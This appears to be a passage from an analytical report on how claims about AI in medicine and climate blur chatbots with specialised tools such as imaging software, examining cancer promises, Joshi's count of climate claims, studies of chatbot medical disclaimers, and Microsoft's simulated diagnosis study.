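AI Now also describes Google more accurately than Anthropic. It fairly describes Google as moving from healthcare to a long list of requests for lighter regulation. But it says that Anthropic's proposal refers back to a prediction by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of ending cancer in five years. The proposal cites Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for its account of powerful AI, and never mentions cancer. The essay's forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, which is a longer wait than AI Now implies.

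The same passage also conflates the technologies somewhat in the other direction. AI Now cites a paper from June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to argue that AI often fails at basic tasks. Failures of that older software are poor evidence about the general-purpose models whose makers AI Now is criticising.

### Cancer at the launch of data centres and supercomputers

Some announcements link cancer to computing power more explicitly than the submissions do. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a planned $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure. At the event Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, which builds data centres, talked about a cancer vaccine. By AI Now's account, the plan needed blood tests that detect cancer early, gene sequencing of the tumour, a vaccine design, and robots that could make the vaccine within 48 hours. AI might help with every step, but a data centre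 would not supply the blood samples, the robots or the patients for a clinical trial.

Fortune's *The U.S. just bet $1 billion that AI supercomputers can turn most* (2025) reports a similar promise from US Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who said new government supercomputers could turn most cancers from death sentences into manageable conditions within eight years. Trey Ideker, a cancer researcher at the University of California, San Diego, thought AI and large datasets could make a "massive dent" in cancer in that time, but did not think AI alone would solve it.

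Ideker divided Wright's promise into two parts. He expects researchers to be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030. Patients whose tumours don't respond to any existing drug would need a new one designed quickly, and he told Fortune he would bet against that problem being solved by 2030. He also said that connecting the new computers to the hospitals that generate the data would help science most. Neuro-VL, which outperformed general-purpose models, also had access to hospital data.

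The data-centre advertisements that journalists have described mostly promote jobs, growth and clean energy rather than progress against cancer. Grist reports that Virginia Connects, an industry-affiliated group, spent at least $700,000 on digital marketing in Virginia in the 2024 fiscal year. Its television spot promised clean energy and good jobs. Meta spent at least $5 million on a spot about jobs in Altoona, Iowa, which it aired in places such as Sacramento and Washington, D.C. E&E News' *Data centers have a political problem* describes a campaign to present data centres as sources of jobs and growth.

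The campaign spread in 2026. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) reports that the president of the trade group behind the Oregon advertisements said they would explain how data centres operate, why they matter to daily life, and how they use water and pay for energy. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) describes another group, with about $50 million, that planned to start its data centre campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

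These advertisements respond to people who might live beside a data centre, whose complaints are about bills, water and noise more than medicine. The cancer promise seems to appear mainly in speeches and interviews by executives and officials, so it is less central to the public campaign for data centres than a reader of AI Now's critique might expect.

### A count of climate claims

The evidence so far consists of examples, and anyone can pick examples to suit an argument. The best measurement of how often people mix up kinds of AI in this way comes from the climate debate, where companies argue that AI will cut more emissions than its data centres cause. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the energy analyst Ketan Joshi tested that argument by sorting the claims behind it. Six environmental groups commissioned his work.

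He started with eight prominent publications: two chapters of an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, an academic article by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, Google's 2025 environmental report, and four publications from Microsoft or one of its executives. He extracted all 154 statements that some use of AI would reduce greenhouse gas emissions, then classified each by type of AI and type of evidence. Where a claim had several references, he recorded the strongest.

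| Type of AI | Joshi's example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Better wind forecasts | Traditional |
| Computer vision | Spotting regrowth of vegetation in satellite images | Traditional |
| Physical | Automated laboratories that make materials for solar panels | Traditional |
| Narrow generative | A chatbot trained only on UN climate reports | Traditional |
| Unclear | Too little information, or several types at once | Traditional |
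| Consumer generative | A general-use chatbot trained on vast amounts of data | Generative |

Of the 154 claims, 150 (97%) concerned traditional AI and only four consumer generative AI. All four came from a Microsoft playbook published in 2023. One was that GitHub Copilot helped programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is a measure of coding speed rather than emissions. Joshi found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions.

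The split matters because the two kinds of AI use very different amounts of electricity. Joshi cites scenarios by the energy company Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much power as traditional AI in 2030. If those scenarios are right, most of the promised benefit comes from traditional AI and most of the new demand from generative AI. David Rolnick, a researcher who co-founded a non-profit on climate and machine learning, has made the same complaint and adds that people can have the helpful kind without the other.

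Joshi also found that the evidence for the benefits was thin. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Another 29% cited corporate publications, and the remaining 8% or so cited news media, institutions or unpublished papers. Some of the references were very weak. He traced the IEA report's claim that AI tools can avoid up to half of building-material waste to the website of a construction cost-estimating company, which offered no primary evidence.

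Google's solar tool is the example closest to radiology, because it also uses computer vision for one defined job, which is mapping roofs where solar panels could go. Google said the tool would help partners cut six million tonnes of emissions, about 6,000 times the roughly 1,000 tonnes from running it in 2024. Joshi read the footnotes and found that the six million tonnes covered all the emissions the panels avoided, including emissions avoided by panels that people would have installed anyway. If the tool were responsible for one in every hundred installations, its share would be 60,000 tonnes. The headline figure would then be a hundred times too large, though the tool could still be well worth having, since its share would be 60 times its own emissions.

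Google's statement that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030 is also widely repeated. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated from its "experience with clients". Khoo (2026) argues in *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine* that regulators should hold such claims to the standards they apply to other advertising, such as a drug company's claim that its product cures a disease. Khoo works for Friends of the Earth, one of the groups that commissioned the count.

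### What the count misses

Joshi's finding about types of AI depends partly on how he classified them. He counted a chatbot trained only on climate reports as traditional AI, though it is technically much closer to ChatGPT than to a wind forecast. His 97% is therefore the share of claims that aren't about consumer chatbots, which is larger than the share unrelated to generative AI. He also counted 17 unclear claims as traditional because he could at least rule out consumer chatbots. Moving all 17 to the other group would still leave 133 claims, or 86%, as traditional, so that choice alone doesn't change the overall picture.

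The report does not describe a second person independently sorting the claims, which is the usual check on this kind of work. Half of the publications came from Microsoft, so one company's habits strongly affect the result. Joshi has published his data, so a sceptic can redo the sorting.

A count also gives equal weight to a claim about a single shipping line and a claim about a whole country's power grid. Joshi did not examine the mathematical models that the IEA and Stern used to estimate a net global benefit, and defenders of AI's climate record rely heavily on those models. He argues that they inherit the weakness of the examples that go into them, which is plausible but untested.

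Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), a press release from another of the commissioning groups, goes further than the data by calling 74% of the claims "unproven". The 74% is the share of claims that did not cite a published academic paper, and whether a claim cites a paper does not settle whether it is true. Joshi acknowledges that many of the examples cite published work and that some involve measured reductions in emissions. The finding about types of AI is more useful than the 74% for studying conflation.

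### Whether the method would work for health

Nobody seems to have produced a comparable count of health claims, but Google's opening sentence to the White House shows how such a count might work. The sentence cited a company blog post, a news article and a consultancy's report, so Joshi's rules would place it among the 74% of claims without published academic evidence. Yet the news article was about AlphaFold, whose creators won a Nobel Prize for published research. Joshi's rules measure how well an author supports a claim, and checking whether the claim is true would be a separate step.

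The share of claims about traditional AI would probably be lower in health than in climate, because hospitals have found real uses for language models. In a health report, Google says that its generative AI has supported 21 million nurse handoffs at HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital chain. In the same list, it says that "AI-based diagnosis" of tuberculosis, cancer and an eye disease has reached millions of people in India, Thailand and Africa. Google uses both claims to support the statement that AI is revolutionising healthcare. A count would list them separately, and neither figure measures how many patients did better as a result.

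Doing the count properly would require changing two of Joshi's categories. "Published academic research" is too broad for medicine, since it would put the Swedish mammography trial in the same category as a benchmark of 50 difficult images. Sorting by study design, with randomised trials at the top, would be much more informative. The types of AI would also need an entry for systems like Neuro-VL that both interpret scans and answer questions.

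Many health claims would still be impossible to sort. Hassidim and Chou (2026) write in *Google Research at The Check Up* that AI can be instrumental in helping billions of people live longer, healthier lives. That may turn out to be true, but it doesn't identify any particular software, so anyone classifying the claim carefully would have to mark it "unclear". In a count of health claims, the number marked "unclear" might be the most interesting result.

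### The industry's reply

Defenders of broad claims can answer that the promise to cure cancer concerns general-purpose models much more capable than those of 2025, so the fact that narrower tools have done best so far does not count against it.

Amodei's essay makes this case for AI that would act as a "virtual biologist", designing experiments, directing laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is to picture AI as a tool for analysing data. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that many of them could have come years earlier if more talented people had been looking. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

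He uses AlphaFold as evidence, but he calls it a proof of principle from "a narrow tool in a narrow domain", so readers can see that he is reasoning by analogy and decide how far to accept the analogy. Google Cloud's *Accelerate scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), a set of sales slides, is less careful. It puts AlphaFold, Gemini and the genetics model AlphaGenome on one timeline of the company's breakthroughs. The dates are accurate, but the product on sale is Co-Scientist, a research assistant, and a buyer could easily credit it with AlphaFold's achievements.

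The reply has become stronger since AI Now wrote. In 2026 general-purpose models produced research results of their own, including proofs for mathematical problems that had been open for decades. These results are direct evidence that the technology in question can make discoveries. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027 also looks much less bold than it did in March 2025.

A computer can check a proof, but a cancer drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's co-scientist, told R&D World that an AI can generate thousands of research ideas but a laboratory can't test them all. Amodei accepts that experiments take time that intelligence cannot eliminate. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that very effective ones would move faster, like the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine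 months. This is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will find drugs with very large effects.

His figures for cancer can be checked against each other. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he suggests that AI could make reductions of 95% or more possible. If the 2% trend simply continued, the share of today's death rate that remained after 50 and 100 years would be:

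$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36 \qquad\qquad 0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$$

Compressing 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress into a decade would cut the death rate by 64% to 87%. A 95% cut would take about 148 years at the ordinary pace. To get there, AI would have to improve on the trend as well as speed it up. Amodei hopes it will, through drugs that stop tumours very early and treatments fitted to each tumour's genes. He also says that his predictions do not follow any rigorous method and that rare, difficult cancers may well persist.

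A legislator who finds this forecast convincing has a reason to support more computing power, because the models would need it. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the forecast is to be right and what else the electricity could be used for. The mammography trials and the FDA's clearances add very little to the case, since they concern software that already runs without 50 new gigawatts. The forecast also does not settle Google's other requests, because someone could believe that general-purpose models will help cure cancer and still want states to be able to regulate them in the meantime.

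## What patients and news readers are told about medical AI

A woman who has read that AI helps find breast cancer may reasonably decide to show her mammogram to a chatbot. The news was about software such as Transpara, which she can't use at home. Often neither the news nor the chatbot's reply mentions this.

### Giving a chatbot the scan or the report

Patients now often see their results before anyone has explained them. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients opened 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who had ordered the scan did. It also reports that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure includes questions about sleep and diet, so it is a poor guide to how many people upload scans, which only the chatbot companies can count.

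Some patients give a chatbot the written report rather than the image. Morris Panner, president of the imaging software company Intelerad, did this with his own results. The chatbot replied that he seemed generally fine but might want to ask a doctor a question or two. It was working from a radiologist's written conclusions, a task that suits language models well.

In October 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, encouraged users of his social network X to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok. He described its analysis as already quite accurate and asked people to report its mistakes, which in effect made patients the testers. Musk gave no figure that a patient could check, and ten months later Grok-4 did poorly on the hard cases in the RadLE benchmark.

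### How often the reply includes a warning

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often chatbots warn patients that their replies aren't medical advice. Between February and April 2025 they submitted 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays, 500 skin images and 500 written medical questions, three times each, to models released since 2022. With each image they asked a patient's question, such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They counted a disclaimer only if the reply stated explicitly that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

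Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI answers containing a medical disclaimer fell sharply. On written questions, it fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. On images, it fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. According to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, the version of the study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025 has the same figures.

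The 1.05% does not match the results for individual models, which the table shows.

| Model | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 34% | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Grok Beta (2023) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

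The six disclaimer rates for 2023 average 20%, close to the published figure. The twelve for 2025 average 10.4%, about ten times the published figure. By these averages, the overall rate roughly halved. Disclaimers almost disappeared from the OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models, but Google's still included them in more than two-thirds of replies about chest X-rays. A patient's chance of getting a warning therefore depended mostly on which company's model they used.

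The years are the models' release years, since the researchers ran every test in 2025. They tested the models through programming interfaces, so their counts leave out any general notice that a chatbot's website displays around the reply. OpenAI's warning about medical images is in its guide for developers, which few patients will open.

*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* reports that GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its replies about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found one in at most 11.7% of its replies about mammograms. The hip study probably used a looser definition than Sharma and colleagues did, since its typical example told parents that the child's medical team must review the X-ray. GPT-4o may also include disclaimers more often when the question is about a sick child.

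*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on low back pain, including several newer than those in the *npj* study. The models included disclaimers in 82.8% of replies to written questions but only 28% of replies about images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none with images, although each model was asked only five image questions. These studies show that a patient can upload a scan to a leading model and get an interpretation with no statement of its limits, but they don't support a single disclaimer rate for chatbots in general.

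Sharma and colleagues found that models were more likely to include a disclaimer when the image showed something dangerous. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 52% of mammograms in BI-RADS category 5, the most suspicious on the scale that radiologists use, against 34% of mammograms overall. But if a model mistakes a cancer for normal tissue, its reply will probably resemble its replies about healthy breasts, which carry fewer disclaimers. A patient whose cancer was missed would then be among the least likely to see a warning.

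*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* describes the evidence on how well disclaimers work as inconclusive. Some earlier work suggests that disclaimers alone barely affect what users think or do, while another study found that people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Even if the usual disclaimer works, it would do little to stop patients from confusing the two technologies, because a patient can know that a chatbot isn't a doctor and still believe it is the AI that finds breast cancer. A more useful disclaimer would say that the evidence for AI in mammography comes from other software and that the chatbot isn't approved for reading mammograms.

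### "ChatGPT surpassed specialized medical tools"

That phrase comes from the headline of *A surprise in the AI world*, which The Jerusalem Post published on 2 November 2026. A patient choosing between a chatbot and a hospital's imaging software could easily take it as advice.

The article is about a study in *Nature Medicine* by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers compared two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. Both specialised tools are language models that doctors use to look up medical evidence. The tests were 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA), 500 tasks from HealthBench, which scores how well answers agree with doctors' judgement, and 100 queries that doctors had typed into a language model at work. TechTarget's *General-purpose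 AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on the first two tests.

| Tool | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The general-purpose models also did better on the doctors' queries, and the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. The margins vary a lot. Claude beat OpenEvidence by more than 14 points on HealthBench, but by only three questions out of 500 on MedQA, which could easily be luck.

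These tests contain written questions, and the study included no software that reads scans. But a mammography system is a specialised medical tool in the ordinary sense, so a reader of the headline could conclude that ChatGPT had beaten it. In at least one specialty, a specialised model did better on scans. Neuro-VL, which was trained on hospital brain scans, beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin.

The article itself is more careful. Its author, Ido Wolf, who directs the oncology division at Ichilov Medical Center in Tel Aviv, names both clinical tools, describes the three tests correctly and limits his conclusion to "some cognitive tasks". But he also writes that "systems designed for narrow and well-defined tasks" may exist in the future. Hospitals have had such systems for years. Wolf may have meant only language models, but a reader who knows AI mainly through chatbots would conclude that the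 kind of AI with the best evidence in cancer screening does not exist yet.

heise online's *Medicine* introduced a different error by describing the losers as "specialized small language models". According to TechTarget, the companies do not publish their tools' architectures or the models underneath, so an outsider has no way to know whether they are small. A reader might take the result as proof that size wins, when the tools could differ in many other ways.

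The comparison between language models is contested. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that peer reviewers raised a major limitation, which was that general-purpose models may have been trained on the benchmark questions and their answers. In response, Oermann's team added the 100 doctors' queries, and three of twelve doctors judged each answer without knowing which tool had written it. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, found this the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi also thought the fluent, conversational style of general-purpose models would appeal to the judges.

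OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had earlier asked for access to its model to power an in-house medical AI. Oermann stands by the results and says his team disclosed its interests as required. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general-purpose models, but the company had a much more obvious conflict of interest in that study, since it helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

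Even if Oermann's team is right on every point, a doctor can use the result to choose which language model to ask about a drug interaction, but it has no bearing on whether to buy imaging software.

### Diagnosis from descriptions of scans

Microsoft's study of its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's own announcement was titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). International Business Times UK (2026) ran a headline about Microsoft's claim that the system is "Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors" and explained underneath that the research used simulations.

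*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the simulation turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview.

1. The doctor or the AI gets a short summary, such as a woman of 29 with a sore throat, swelling and bleeding that antibiotics have not helped.
2. They ask questions or order specific tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which holds the full case, replies in text.
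3. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies found problems with eight.
4. They commit to one diagnosis. Another language model marks it against the published answer, and software adds up the cost of the tests.

MAI-DxO is a way of running an existing general-purpose model so that it simulates five doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a ranked list of possible diseases and another argues against the leading diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, run without the panel, identified the antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered tests including a brain MRI, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The simulated panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right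 for $795.

*Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), a Fox News story on the website of the Maryland radio station WFMD, carries a picture whose file name describes a senior woman doctor and a brain scan. But neither the AI nor the doctors in the test looked at any scans. If they ordered a chest CT, they got a written description of what it showed. Someone at the original hospital had already interpreted the images, so the AI's success depended partly on radiologists' work. The story's text is better, and explains early on that the research was a simulation and that the doctors were not specialists working together.

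The doctors' scores also depended on the rules. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists and barred them from looking anything up, partly because the original cases are online. The doctors got 20% of the cases right, and one version of MAI-DxO got 80%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results published in *Science*.

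| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Complex, doctors with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The AI's lead is large in every row, but it shrinks as the conditions come closer to ordinary practice. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) is a fair headline. In the page's shorter browser title, Fox Business dropped the word "generalist" and wrote that the tool diagnoses complex cases "twice as well as doctors". A hospital would normally send such patients to specialists, and Microsoft did not test any specialist teams.

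Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system finds disease in people who have none, because none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. This false-alarm rate matters more to patients at home than to hospitals, since most people who ask a chatbot about a headache don't have a brain tumour. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston interact with the system while doctors assess them independently. That study could measure the false-alarm rate if it includes enough people with minor problems.

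A casual reader would be right to infer that general-purpose models are very good at solving written medical puzzles. In the 2025 version, o3, a general-purpose model, got 78.6% of the cases right without the panel. The inference doesn't extend to a person who has an image nobody has interpreted, or who doesn't know which test to ask for and gives an incomplete account of the symptoms.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, concluded from studies of AI in medicine that for "cognitive medical functions" care by AI alone is likely to be better than care by doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI (*JAMA*, 2026). John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of those studies were simulations (Landymore, 2026, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*). He also pointed to a study which found that most patients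 had trouble getting the expertise they needed from a chatbot. His second objection seems stronger. A simulation can help show how well an AI reasons, but Microsoft's gave the AI accurate findings in clinical language, which few patients can provide.

### Whether people distinguish kinds of AI

These headlines would do little harm if readers already distinguished chatbots from imaging software. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, about 65% said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, and 79% said they would not want an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. At least 44% must therefore have wanted AI for skin cancer screening but not a chatbot for mental health support (65 + 79 − 100 = 44).

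A large share of people therefore don't hold a single opinion of "AI in medicine". However, Pew's two questions differed in the task as well as the technology. Someone might reject a chatbot for depression because the subject is intimate, but be happy to ask one about a mole. The survey is also old, and its respondents had barely had time to try ChatGPT. Wolf describes his 88-year-old mother using one general-purpose model for cheesecake recipes and medical questions without asking whether it is "medical AI". He approves because he thinks people should care whether an answer is good, not what the product is called. That principle is sound for a hospital that can compare test results, but his mother has no way to check whether an answer is good.

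Surveys of this kind measure what people think about different uses of AI. They can't show that conflating chatbots with imaging software changed anyone's mind, because people may dislike the two for separate reasons. To test this, researchers could show half of a group the headline about ChatGPT and specialised tools, and the other half a version stating that language models had answered written questions better than two reference products for doctors. They could then ask everyone whether they would rely on a chatbot to read a mammogram. A difference between the groups would measure the effect of the wording. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so it is plausible but untested that loose headlines lead people to give their scans to chatbots.

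### Whether chatbots' failures harm imaging tools

Bad news about chatbots could also affect how people see imaging software. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit in *BMJ Open* in which researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. Experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic. The headline correctly names chatbots, but the article explains only much later that the researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have inflated the rate. The chatbots did better on cancer than on nutrition or athletic performance. All the questions were in text, so the audit provides no evidence about software that reads scans.

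A woman put off by that headline might still refuse to let software score her mammogram. Experiments by Manoli and colleagues on how distrust spreads from one AI to others make this plausible, but no participant had to accept or refuse medical care.

The Swedish mammography trial gives a baseline for what women actually do. Only about one woman in 600 opted out, and almost all the women made their choice before ChatGPT existed. If a similar trial in the same region found many more refusals today, chatbots would be one possible reason, along with everything else people have since heard about AI. England's new EDITH trial won't be directly comparable, because it will recruit different women under a different programme.

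The harm would depend on whether women who refused the software still attended screening. In the Swedish trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. If 1,000 women rejected the software but still had two radiologists read their mammograms, screening would find one or two fewer cancers. If they stayed away altogether, it would miss about six. Researchers studying distrust of AI in screening should therefore count missed appointments as well as refusals of the software. Screening programmes could limit the harm from distrust carried over from language models by offering a reading without the software to any woman who asks for one.
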